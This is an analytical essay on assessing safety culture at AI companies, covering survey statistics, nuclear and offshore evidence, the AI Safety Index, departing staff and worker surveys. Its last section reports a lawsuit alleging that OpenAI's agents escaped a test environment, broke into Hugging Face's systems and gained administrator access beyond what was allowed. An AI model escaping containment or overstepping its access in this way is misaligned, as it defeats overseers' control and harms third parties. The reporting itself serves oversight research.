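Here s² is the variance of the group's answers and σ²_E is the variance expected if people answered at random. On a five-point scale, random answers average 3, and the squared distances of the five possible answers from 3 are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. These average 2, so σ²_E is 2. The index is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when the answers vary as much as random ones would.

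Two hypothetical teams of ten both average 4.0 on the statement about reporting problems. In team X, two people answer 3, six answer 4 and two answer 5. The variance is 0.44, so r_wg is 1 − 0.44/2 = 0.78. In team Y, seven people answer 5, one answers 3 and two answer 1. The variance is 2.89 and r_wg is −0.44, which means the answers vary more than random answers would.

In team X, the average is a fair description of what most people think. In team Y, nobody gave the average answer of 4. Most of the team feel entirely safe reporting a problem, but two members feel not at all safe, perhaps because they have reported one before. A culture is by definition shared, so an average describes a team's culture only if its members agree. Team Y may have two subcultures, or one manager who treats people unequally, and an assessor would have to find out which.

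Researchers often treat an index of 0.7 as sufficient agreement, but this is a rule of thumb. The index also depends on how random answers are assumed to be distributed. Employees rarely use the whole scale, and many give their employer a 4 without much thought. If careless respondents chose only among 3, 4 and 5, the expected variance would be 0.67 instead of 2, and team X's index would fall from 0.78 to 0.33. A company that chose the assumed distribution itself could therefore make weak agreement look strong.

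High agreement also does not prove that a culture is good. A team's r_wg is 1 whether everyone answers 1 or everyone answers 5 out of fear.

### What a company average hides

An AI company might have 1,000 employees, of whom 50 run its dangerous tests, such as trying to make a model help with a cyberattack. If the other 950 give the company an average of 4.2 for safety culture and the testing team gives it 2.0, the company's mean is (950 × 4.2 + 50 × 2.0)/1,000 = 4.09. That looks good, but it hides the low score from the team with the most relevant experience.

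The team of 50 testers could not have changed the result much. Even if they had all given the lowest possible answer, the company's mean would have been 4.04, which would still pass if the pass mark were 4.

The agreement index, r_wg, might not reveal the problem. Suppose the variance is 0.3 both among the testers and among everyone else, so that r_wg is 0.85 within each group. The gap between the groups adds about 0.23 to the variance for the whole company, which lowers the company's r_wg to about 0.74, still above the usual threshold of 0.7.

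Assessors should report survey results by team, and decide before the survey which teams matter most. At an AI developer, these would include the teams that test models, secure them and decide when to release them. Reporting by team makes anonymity harder to protect, because the manager of a team of six may be able to guess who gave which answer. An assessor could withhold the figures for very small teams from the company and interview their members instead.

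Averaging across traits causes the same difficulty. If a company scored 4 on eight of the NRC's nine traits and 1 on the environment for raising concerns, its average would be 3.67. But a low score on that trait casts doubt on the other eight scores, since they also depend on staff answering honestly. A regulator could avoid this by setting a minimum for each trait, or by using the questionnaire only to decide where to look and basing the rating on all the evidence.

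If assessors rate the traits themselves, they need written descriptions of what a 2 or a 4 looks like, and at least two of them should rate each trait separately before discussing their ratings. Otherwise a score might depend more on which assessor visited than on the company. Even then, the gap between 2 and 3 may not equal the gap between 3 and 4, so averages and small differences deserve little weight.

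### People who do not answer

Suppose that 60 per cent of a company's staff complete the questionnaire and 80 per cent of those respondents answer favourably. Only 48 per cent of all staff (0.6 × 0.8) have then given favourable answers, but the company could still announce that 80 per cent of its staff think well of its safety culture.

The views of the other 40 per cent, who did not take part, are unknown. The true share could be anywhere from 48 per cent, if none of them would have answered favourably, to 88 per cent, if all of them would have. The survey alone cannot narrow this range.

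The extremes are unlikely, but there is no reason to assume that employees who did not respond hold the same views as those who did. Some are busy or on leave. Others may distrust the promise of anonymity or think answering is pointless, and these are the attitudes the survey is meant to detect. If only 40 per cent of nonrespondents would have answered favourably, the true share would be 64 per cent.

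The IAEA warns that response rates below 70 per cent can compromise a survey's validity, but results can mislead even at 70 per cent. If 80 per cent of respondents were favourable at that response rate, the share of all staff who are favourable could be anywhere from 56 to 86 per cent. The width of this range equals the share of staff who did not answer, so a 90 per cent response rate would narrow it to ten points.

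An assessor can reduce the uncertainty by comparing response rates across teams and interviewing a random sample of staff, including people who may have ignored the questionnaire. Pressing everyone to respond is riskier, because employees whose manager chases them may return the questionnaire but answer less honestly. None of these figures accounts for dishonest responses.

### An illustration for an AI developer

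The nuclear methods would need some adapting for an AI company. The following is an illustration of how an assessor might adapt them, not an established instrument.

The assessor would learn most from observing launch reviews, where a company decides whether to release a model, and incident reviews, where it discusses what went wrong. Before a launch review, she would read the test reports and note any reservations in them, then check during the meeting whether the people making the decision were told about them. She would also note whether the release date was already fixed, and whether people responded to bad news by asking about the finding or about the person who reported it. In an incident review, she would note whether participants only identified the engineer who made the mistake or also asked why the mistake was possible.

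The assessor would need to attend several meetings of each kind and choose them herself. She could also compare them with the minutes of meetings held before the assessment began, in case people behave better when she is present. AI companies settle many matters in chat channels and shared documents, so she would need confidential access to those and to staff.

Records would show what happened when nobody was watching. Three kinds seem especially useful:

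- **Overruled objections.** The assessor would look at who objected to a decision, who overruled them, what reasons they gave, and what happened to the objector's career. A company with no recorded objections may have had no disagreements, or its staff may have stopped objecting.
- **Delayed launches.** She would compare the original date with the actual one and read the reasons written down at the time. A company might later describe a delay caused by a shortage of computing power as caution.
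- **Time from warning to action.** She would trace warnings from the first message to the fix, or to a reasoned decision to do nothing.

The time a company takes to resolve staff warnings is easy to misreport. Suppose staff raised ten warnings, and the company resolved eight in five days each but left two open for 200 days. The average for resolved warnings is five days, which sounds excellent. Including the two open warnings at their current age brings the average to 44 days, and it rises while they stay open. The assessor should list open warnings separately and ask first about the oldest and most serious ones.

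A small random sample can also miss a pattern. If managers had improperly overruled 10 of 200 objections, an assessor who read 20 at random would miss all 10 about a third of the time. She would do better to read every objection to a major release as well as a random sample.

In interviews, questions about particular events would be more revealing than questions about values, because almost everyone will agree that safety matters. She might ask:

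- When did a safety concern last change a release date, and who decided?
- What happened after the last warning you raised?
- Who could stop the next release, and what would it cost them to do it?
- Which test result surprised you most this year, and what did your team do about it?
- What do people here know but avoid saying in launch reviews?

Assessors should ask executives and junior researchers the same questions. If the chief executive says that anyone can stop a release, but nobody on the testing team can explain how, assessors learn more from the disagreement than from either answer alone.

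Some traits used in nuclear assessments would need a different emphasis. The nuclear industry has refined its operating procedures over decades, so a plant's failure to follow them is often a warning sign. An AI developer may be writing its procedures as it goes along, and staff could follow a bad test plan perfectly. An assessor would have to give more weight to whether staff question the plan and revise it when a model behaves unexpectedly.

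The timing would also have to change, because a frontier AI developer may release several models and hire many of its staff in the two or three years between full nuclear assessments. The IAEA already favours smaller, continuing checks between full assessments. For an AI company, these could include reviewing unresolved warnings and overruled objections before each major release, when the pressure to ignore them is greatest.

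## Whether the scores predict accidents

The third premise of the argument for a requirement is that an outsider can measure safety culture well enough to act on the result. That depends on whether companies with low scores go on to have more accidents, since a regulator would otherwise have little reason to act on a score. In 2004, Cooper and Phillips wrote in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* that researchers had struggled for 25 years to find evidence linking safety climate to safety performance. The evidence has improved since then, but nearly all of it comes from questionnaires, so it concerns climate more than culture.

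### Climate and injuries

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, report an average correlation between safety climate and injuries. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities move together. A negative correlation here means that workplaces with a better safety climate tend to have fewer injuries.

Many researchers survey workers and then count the previous year's injuries. But employees may think less of their employer after an accident, so a low score may result from past injuries rather than predict future ones. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) therefore separates studies that measured safety climate before the injuries from those that measured it afterwards. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) summarises two earlier meta-analyses,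 by Clarke (2006) and Christian and colleagues (2009).

| Meta-analysis | Whose views | When researchers measured climate | Results combined | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | Individuals and groups | Before accidents | 6 | −0.35 |
| Clarke | Individuals and groups | After accidents | 25 | −0.22 |
| Christian and colleagues | Groups | Before and after, not separated | 6 | −0.39 |
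| Beus and colleagues | Groups | Before injuries | 11 | −0.24 |
| Beus and colleagues | Groups | After injuries | 10 | −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues | Individuals | After injuries | 32 | −0.16 |

Clarke's meta-analysis found a stronger link when the survey came before the injuries (Beus's group gives her figure as −0.33), while the meta-analysis by Beus's group found a slightly weaker one. Clarke had mixed individuals' opinions with the shared opinions of whole groups, which may explain the difference. For a regulator, the most relevant figure is probably −0.24, because it comes from surveys of groups taken before the injuries. It rests on only 11 widely varying results. Beus's group estimates that the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18 depending on the setting, so in some workplaces a better climate might even go with more injuries.

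A correlation of −0.24 means that scores and injury rates share about 6 per cent of their variation, which is the square of the correlation. Suppose a regulator surveys 200 workplaces and divides them into a low-scoring and a high-scoring half. If scores and injury rates both follow a bell curve, about 58 of the 100 low scorers will have a worse injury rate than the typical workplace, compared with 42 of the 100 high scorers. That difference is large enough to help an inspector decide where to go first. But a regulator that closed every low scorer would close about 42 workplaces with better injury rates than the typical workplace, and leave open about 42 with worse rates.

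Underreporting may hide part of the link between scores and injuries. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because employees fear discipline. A workplace with a bad safety climate may therefore record few injuries. Some questionnaires exaggerate the link by asking how dangerous the job is, since people in dangerous jobs get hurt more often however seriously their employer takes safety. Beus and colleagues found that such irrelevant questions strengthened the correlation with past injuries.

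Safety climate correlates more strongly with safe behaviour, such as following procedures, than with injuries. Morrow and colleagues put the correlations with behaviour at 0.43 to 0.61. However, these figures rely on employees' reports of their own behaviour, and someone who wants to make a good impression may praise both the company and themselves.

Beus's group found that staff's view of management's commitment to safety had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, and it was the only aspect of climate whose link held up across settings. Higher ratings of safety procedures and communication were weakly correlated with more injuries, though each result came from only four studies. These findings are the most useful ones for choosing an assessment's questions. The result for management's commitment fits INSAG's view that safety culture flows down from senior management.

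Later meta-analyses have done more to broaden the subject than to make the estimate more precise. *Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011) examines how safety outcomes relate to job demands, job resources, burnout and engagement. *How is safety climate formed* (He, 2019) covers possible causes of safety climate, including employees' personalities, their jobs and their relations with managers. If personality affects how people rate their employer, a company's score partly reflects whom it hires.

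### The American nuclear plants

Worker injuries are a poor proxy for reactor accidents. Morrow's group had better data, because the American nuclear industry keeps detailed operating records. In the summer of 2010, an online survey went to 6,333 randomly chosen workers and contractors, of whom 48 per cent responded. After removing incomplete answers, the researchers had 2,876 responses from 63 sites, or 97 per cent of the country's operating plants. The final questionnaire had 60 statements about nine aspects of culture, which staff rated from 1 to 7.

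The researchers then compared each site's average score with eleven measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. On every measure, a higher number means worse performance, so a useful survey should produce negative correlations.

| Performance measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety concerns taken to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings linked to wider weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 |
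| Such findings about human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Such findings about identifying and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Recurring weaknesses not adequately addressed | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
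| Accidents to workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

*Statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.*

Thirteen of these 22 correlations are statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The measures overlap, so one unusual group of plants could affect several correlations, but the whole pattern is unlikely to be luck.

The 2010 figures are weaker evidence of prediction because they include events from the months before the survey, which staff already knew about. The 2011 figures avoid that problem, but a plant that ran badly in 2010 may have run badly in 2011 for the same reasons, and its staff may have given it a low score because they could see the problems. A regulator already knows how each plant performed last year, so it would want to know whether the survey improves on a forecast based on that record. Morrow and colleagues did not test this.

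Some of the measures are also partly opinions about culture. When NRC inspectors link a finding to a wider weakness, they are judging why something went wrong. A correlation between those judgements and the survey shows that inspectors and staff agree, which is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the survey predicts events. Unplanned shutdowns and lost production depend less on opinion. Their correlations with the survey in 2011 were −0.27 and −0.31, close to those in the research on injuries.

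Morrow and colleagues also report that the nine aspects of culture together account for 23 to 52 per cent of the variation in most of the 2010 measures. These figures overstate the relationship, because with 63 plants, nine columns of random numbers would account for about 15 per cent on average. A standard correction for this reduces the share for unplanned shutdowns from 24 to 12 per cent in 2010 and from 20 to 6 per cent in 2011. The share for concerns that staff took to the NRC remains larger after correction, at 39 per cent in 2011. Plants whose workers saw less of a questioning attitude tended to have more of these concerns in both years.

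The survey did not significantly predict accidents to workers, the outcome most other research has studied. Statements about personal responsibility, such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", also predicted little. Staff gave them an average of 6.54 out of 7, and nearly everyone answered the same way, so the answers could not be used to tell good plants from bad ones.

The researchers worked for the NRC and for the industry's own institute, which owns the survey data, so both employers had some interest in showing that safety culture matters. Even so, the researchers call their findings exploratory and say they have not established cause and effect. They also write that there is no established threshold for a healthy safety culture, and they do not propose one, so the study does not give regulators a pass mark.

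### The Snorre A platform

Even with a correlation across 63 plants, a survey could still be wrong about one of them. Antonsen (2009), in *Assessing safety culture*, compared a 2003 survey on Snorre A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, with two investigations of a very serious incident there in November 2004. Gas escaped from a well during work to prepare it for new drilling, and rose through the seabed beneath the platform. The gas did not ignite and the crew regained control of the well, but an explosion could have killed many people.

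The survey had given a favourable picture of the platform's safety culture. The investigators, including a team from Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority, instead found failures to follow procedures, poor risk assessment and too little involvement by managers.

The survey recorded what people said about safety, while the investigators examined what they had done. This difference is a more likely explanation for the conflicting findings than a decline in the culture in the year between the survey and the blowout, because habits like these seldom develop so quickly. People who routinely depart from a procedure may stop thinking of it as a departure, and will then sincerely agree that they follow the rules. An average for the whole platform could also have hidden problems among the people responsible for the well.

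The other possibility is that the investigators were too harsh. They knew that the well had blown out, and people who know the outcome tend to see earlier decisions as more obviously wrong than they looked at the time. Any large organisation has some ignored procedures and hurried meetings, but usually nobody writes a report about them. The American National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) shows how readily investigators turn to safety culture as an explanation. It was not an explicit part of the committee's task, but the members "quickly came to understand" that a weak safety culture had been an important contributing factor. They may well have been right, but if investigators would reach the same conclusion after almost any accident, that conclusion is weak evidence about the organisation in question.

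*Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of Norwegian petroleum regulation, warns that blaming a poor safety culture may end the search for causes too early. It suggests that investigators who blamed widespread rule-breaking on culture may have encouraged companies to concentrate on enforcing the rules, when in some cases the rules themselves might have been the problem.

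Researchers could measure the effect of hindsight by giving investigators the records of several platforms, only some of which later had a blowout, without telling them which. If the investigators found equally bad cultures on all of them, the criticism of Snorre A would be much weaker. That result would not vindicate the survey, though, because the platform came close to disaster a year after its staff had described a good culture. The correlations in the meta-analyses are modest enough that many organisations with good scores will have accidents. Snorre A shows that a good score does not guarantee safety, but a single platform is not enough evidence to conclude that scores are worthless.

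### What questionnaires can measure

The Dutch safety researcher Frank Guldenmund argues more broadly that questionnaires have had little success in reaching the core of an organisation's culture. In Schein's terms, they collect espoused values and miss the underlying assumptions. This is an objection to their construct validity, or how well they measure what they are meant to measure. A questionnaire could predict injuries moderately well and still lack construct validity, for example if it mainly measured how much people liked their managers.

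The variety of questionnaires supports him. Beus and colleagues examined 29 of them, which had from 3 to 69 questions. They found that researchers had divided safety climate into as few as one component and as many as twelve. If two AI companies used different questionnaires, a regulator could not sensibly compare their scores.

In the nuclear study, workers at the same plant gave answers that were similar enough to each other, and different enough from those at other plants, for the overall average to be a fairly stable description of each site. The survey therefore measured something about the organisation as well as individuals' moods. But only four of the nine traits met the usual standard of stability, so an assessor should be wary of a detailed profile that ranks a company on each one.

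Defenders of safety culture assessment usually reply that nobody should rely on a questionnaire alone. The IAEA insists on several methods for this reason, and Morrow's group says that a survey is not a full assessment. This is a good answer to Guldenmund. For example, an interviewer on Snorre A could have asked a driller to describe the last job that departed from its plan and compared the answer with the log.

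However, the same defence removes most of the statistical support. The meta-analyses and the nuclear study tested questionnaires, so they provide no direct evidence of how accurate a team is when it spends three weeks at a plant. The team may well be more accurate, since it can check what people say against what they do. It may also be less accurate, because its findings depend on the assessors' judgement, which a persuasive manager can influence. To find out, researchers would need to collect full assessments from many organisations and follow what happened afterwards.

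### From injured workers to rare catastrophes

Even a measure validated in factories might not predict accidents at an AI company. A worker who removes a machine's guard risks his own fingers, whereas most of the harm from an untested model would fall on other people. Habits that keep workers from injuring themselves may not keep them from harming others.

There is some evidence that surveys predict some kinds of harm better than others. When Beus's group looked only at injuries serious enough that American employers must report them, the correlation with an earlier survey was −0.08, compared with −0.26 when studies also included minor injuries. The first figure comes from two studies of 50 groups in total, so it may mean nothing. The nuclear plant results are a better guide and more encouraging for AI, because the survey was related to how the plants ran, even though it did not significantly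 predict injuries. For the chemical industry, *Leading and lagging* (Payne, 2010) argues that safety climate should both predict process safety incidents and reflect earlier ones. Such incidents are closer to the dangers of AI than falls and cuts are, but they are still much more common than catastrophes.

It is almost impossible to test directly whether the scores predict catastrophes, because catastrophes are so rare. Suppose that five AI developers with poor cultures each have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and five with good cultures each have a 1 in 1,000 chance. That tenfold difference is far larger than any effect in the research on injuries. The chance that none of the ten causes a catastrophe in a decade is still 0.99^50 × 0.999^50, or about 58 per cent. A ten-year study would therefore most likely observe no catastrophes, and nobody could responsibly wait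 for some to happen. Civil aviation has a milder version of this problem. Lofquist, writing about Norwegian aviation, quotes a 2005 official review that found a high level of safety but qualified its conclusion because there were so few accidents and serious incidents.

The small number of companies also makes a correlation hard to detect. A researcher needs about 85 organisations to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. With ten, only a correlation above 0.63 would be statistically significant, and the average correlations with injuries are all well below that. Morrow and colleagues describe a study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations that had the same problem. Its correlations were mostly in the expected direction, but none was statistically significant.

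Researchers could compare teams instead of companies, since ten developers might have 200 teams between them. Much of the research on injuries compares work groups. But all the teams at a company answer to the same executives, so a study of teams might show which ones handle passwords carelessly without revealing whether the chief executive would delay a launch.

Scores may also go out of date quickly. Beus's group found that the link between climate and later injuries was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period (the average was about nine months). Staff, leaders or working methods may change in the meantime, and last year's score may no longer be accurate for a fast-growing AI developer.

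### How to validate a measure for AI companies

Since researchers can't wait for catastrophes, they would have to see whether scores predict smaller failures that might lead to one. The nuclear study did this by counting unplanned shutdowns. Comparable events at an AI company might include:

- releasing a model before completing a required test
- withdrawing or restricting a model because of a danger that staff had missed
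- finding that a monitoring system had been off or broken
- discovering that a model or an employee had access to systems that should have been closed to them

Records of near misses, in which something went wrong but caused no serious harm, would provide many more events than records of disasters. But a company with a good culture reports a larger share of them. If company A has 20 near misses and its staff report 90 per cent, it records 18. If company B has 40 and its staff report 30 per cent, it records only 12. A researcher who trusted the records would conclude that B was safer, and that the assessor who gave it a low score was wrong.

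A better measure would be events that come to light whether or not anyone reports them. Computer logs show when a monitoring system stopped working, and outside testers can find dangers that the company missed. With the company's permission, an assessor could also plant a harmless fault, such as a plainly wrong test result, and see how long someone takes to report it. Comparing staff reports with these independent records would show how much goes unreported, which is itself useful evidence about the company's culture.

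A convincing study would also have to fix its rules in advance. The assessors would give their scores to a third party before the outcomes were known, and the people counting failures would not see the scores. The researchers would adjust for each company's earlier record and for how risky its work is, because a developer that tests dangerous capabilities will have more incidents than one that does not. They would repeat the study over several releases and at as many companies as would agree. The best time for such a study is before any law attaches consequences to the scores, when companies have less reason to influence them.

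Even a successful study would not test the assumption that the companies with the most small failures are also the most likely to have a catastrophe. This is plausible when both have the same cause. For example, a company that ignores a broken monitor may also ignore a warning of a catastrophe. But a developer with excellent logs, few incidents and diligent staff could still make a single disastrous decision to release a model, which a count of near misses would not have predicted.

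## What outsiders can learn without the company's help

A full assessment requires the company's cooperation, as does most of the research that would validate such assessments. Without that cooperation, outsiders can still consult published ratings, former employees' accounts, third-party surveys, and records of incidents and lawsuits.

### The AI Safety Index

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts grade nine AI companies on their safety practices. The institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July 2026.

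The institute's staff first collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (companies' published plans for managing severe risks), existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Most of the evidence is public, but the institute also sends each company a questionnaire. The experts then give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute converts the letters into numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averages them within each domain, and then averages the six domains for an overall score.

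| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy (0–10) | Answered questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | 5.7 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | 5.4 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C− | 5.6 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | 4.7 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | 0.0 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | 0.5 | No |
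| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | 1.0 | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | 0.0 | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 0.5 | No |

The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but its table gives a C, as does Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The C fits the other results better. Anthropic scored 2.66, just below the 2.7 needed for a B−, and received a C+, so OpenAI's 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, should earn a C.

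Only one of the 37 indicators is mainly about culture. It concerns whether staff can raise safety concerns without fear, and its evidence includes past whistleblowing cases, agreements that stop former staff from criticising the company, leaks, and leaders' statements about dissent. The institute's benchmark for good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The listed evidence includes no such survey for any of the nine companies.

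If an expert weighted everything equally, the indicator would make up a quarter of one domain, or about 4 per cent of the overall score. A company that went from an F to an A on it would gain 0.17 points (4.0/24), about half the gap between neighbouring grades. The institute warns that its focus on documented practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

A few other indicators touch on culture. One does assess conduct, because it covers how companies responded to major safety incidents. Another, on risk governance, mentions a "safety-oriented culture", but the experts judge it mainly from the company's published framework. The two indicators on whistleblowing policy cover only whether a policy is public and how good it is on paper. The institute scores the policy on 29 points, such as whether staff can report anonymously.

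A good policy can coexist with bad treatment of staff. Meta scored 4.7 out of 10 for its policy, close to the leaders, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. Google's policy scored almost the same as Anthropic's, yet Google DeepMind got a C− for governance and Anthropic a B. The experts evidently considered more than the policies, but the grades do not show whether the gap reflects how the companies treat dissent or Anthropic's unusual structure, in which a trust with no financial stake can appoint directors.

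The Index also favours companies that answer questions. The institute gives zero points where it has no information. Google has no public whistleblowing policy, so its score of 5.6 depends largely on its own answers, which the institute cannot verify. A company with an identical policy that ignored the questionnaire would have scored much lower.

The record of past disputes can include cases that have nothing to do with AI. Google's entry includes a sales employee in London who said the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager's sexual misconduct. The judge dismissed her claims. Large companies in countries with employment tribunals and an inquisitive press will accumulate more entries like this. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have none, and the reviewers disagreed about whether that was to their credit or left nothing to evaluate. The institute treats a lack of leaks as a good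 sign because it suggests that companies resolve problems internally, but fear can also stop staff from leaking.

Some indicators measure agreement with the institute's outlook as much as safety, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Mistral said the framework did not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The panel includes David Krueger, a co-author of *Affirmative safety*, and SaferAI supplied the indicators for the safety frameworks, so the Index is not an independent check on the ideas of the people who proposed culture assessments.

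Changes between editions may reveal more about culture than the grades do. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Such a pledge is easy to make, so abandoning it as the danger gets closer is better evidence of a company's priorities than making it. This evidence is still imperfect, because a company that openly withdraws a promise looks worse than one that leaves it on its website and ignores it.

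Readers could learn more about culture from the Index if the institute published a separate grade for it and asked every company to let an outside body run the same staff survey. Companies could refuse the survey, but a refusal would also be informative.

### People who leave

On 3 October 2026, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework (the company's policy on severe risks) and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches.

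His main complaint, quoted in The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*, was that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He objected to its reliance on iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems emerge. In passages quoted by People Matters, a human resources publication, he argued that AI companies should be run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. He also thought the problem went deeper than specific rules or laws.

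An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. In comments reproduced by the newsletter thezvi, Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct" and said practices that were adequate for models a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents.

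Similar criticism of OpenAI goes back at least to May 2024, when Jan Leike resigned. He had co-led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike said his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20 per cent of the company's total. OpenAI closed the team that week and said it was integrating the group more deeply into its research.

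Both men were senior enough to know how the company made safety decisions, and their accounts agree although they left more than two years apart. But people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff. In November 2023, 95 per cent of OpenAI's employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. According to Transformer, Leike and three other safety-minded employees who later left appear not to have signed. Their views of the company's leaders probably differed from their colleagues' well before they left.

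The majority could still be wrong. Employees who stay may own shares that would lose value if the public came to distrust the company. They may also fear for their jobs, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the time of Robinson's essay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up his equity to stay free to criticise the company. Few people can afford to do that. The former Meta director in the non-disparagement dispute faces a $50,000 fine for each breach of an arbitration order that bars her from promoting her memoir. Meta says she broke an agreement she signed when she left.

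The number of public critics is therefore a poor measure of how many employees are worried. For example, two companies might have 1,000 employees each. At one, 20 people think the company is dangerously careless, and half of them resign and say so publicly. At the other, 200 people think so, but only one in 20 speaks out. Both companies would have ten public critics, although the second has ten times as many worried employees.

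Specific claims are more useful than general verdicts, such as that a culture is "broken", because specific claims are much easier for other people to check. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or reactors run without melting down. The company could refute this by naming some. Records of how much computing power each team received would settle Leike's complaint.

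Miles Brundage, who says he helped spread the idea of iterative deployment and now regrets it, suggested a way to make part of Robinson's criticism testable. He distinguishes between releasing a model to learn what only real use can reveal and releasing one with known flaws to ship it sooner. An outsider can sometimes tell which kind of release it was by comparing the safety report published at launch with the problems that emerged later. If the report already described a problem, the company did not need to release the model to discover it.

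Researchers could also correct for some of the selection by using public professional profiles to list everyone who left the company's safety teams in a given year, then asking them all the same questions. The results would include people who left for more money or to move house, but not those who stayed. The researchers could report how many people declined to talk and how many said an agreement prevented them.

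### Checking a survey

A survey can reach people who would never write an essay. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reports on a study by Movchan Agency in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had stayed silent about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. For 54 per cent, this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent cited fear of losing equity.

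The question's wording is the easiest thing to check. Movchan's question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", but the headline mentions only safety. An engineer who did not object to an exaggerated sales claim therefore counts the same as one who did not report a dangerous model. Staying silent once was also enough to be counted, and people with longer careers have had more chances to do so. Twenty-eight per cent had stayed silent only once (82 minus 54).

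The result also depends on who answered. "AI workers" could include both researchers at OpenAI and people who add chatbots to shopping websites, and the second group is far larger. If 30 of 1,000 respondents worked at frontier developers, all 30 could have spoken up every time and the result could still be 82 per cent. To use the figure as evidence about frontier developers, a reader would need a separate result for their employees and the number of them who responded.

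Recruitment method matters more than sample size. With 100 randomly chosen workers, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, and with 1,000 it would be about 2. But those margins don't apply if people chose whether to take part. Suppose that half of all AI workers had ever stayed silent, and that they were four and a half times as likely as the others to answer a survey about silence. About 82 per cent of respondents would report having stayed silent, and recruiting more people in the same way would narrow the margin of error without removing the bias.

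The last check is who published the study and why. Movchan published it on its own blog, so no journal's reviewers had to approve the method, and a striking number brings an agency publicity. The figure could still be right, but a careful reader would look for the full questionnaire, the recruitment method, the dates, and a breakdown by employer before repeating it. Without those details, the 82 per cent describes only the people who answered and cannot be used to compare AI developers.

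The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who want to report risks at leading AI companies, has designed a survey with some of these problems in mind. AIWI says it recruits through channels that give some indication of who respondents are and where they work. It asks about details that only insiders would know, and removes responses that appear to be in bad faith. These checks are better at screening out impostors than at reducing selection bias, since people with something to report may be more likely to answer a whistleblowing group. Respondents do not have to name their employer, which protects them but makes companies harder to compare.

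### California's case against OpenAI

Incidents have one advantage over opinions as evidence because they actually happened. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing of dangerous models, including the July attack in which its AI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta, who said the attack was the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

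Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. It wants a judge to order changes, impose penalties and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on the claims.

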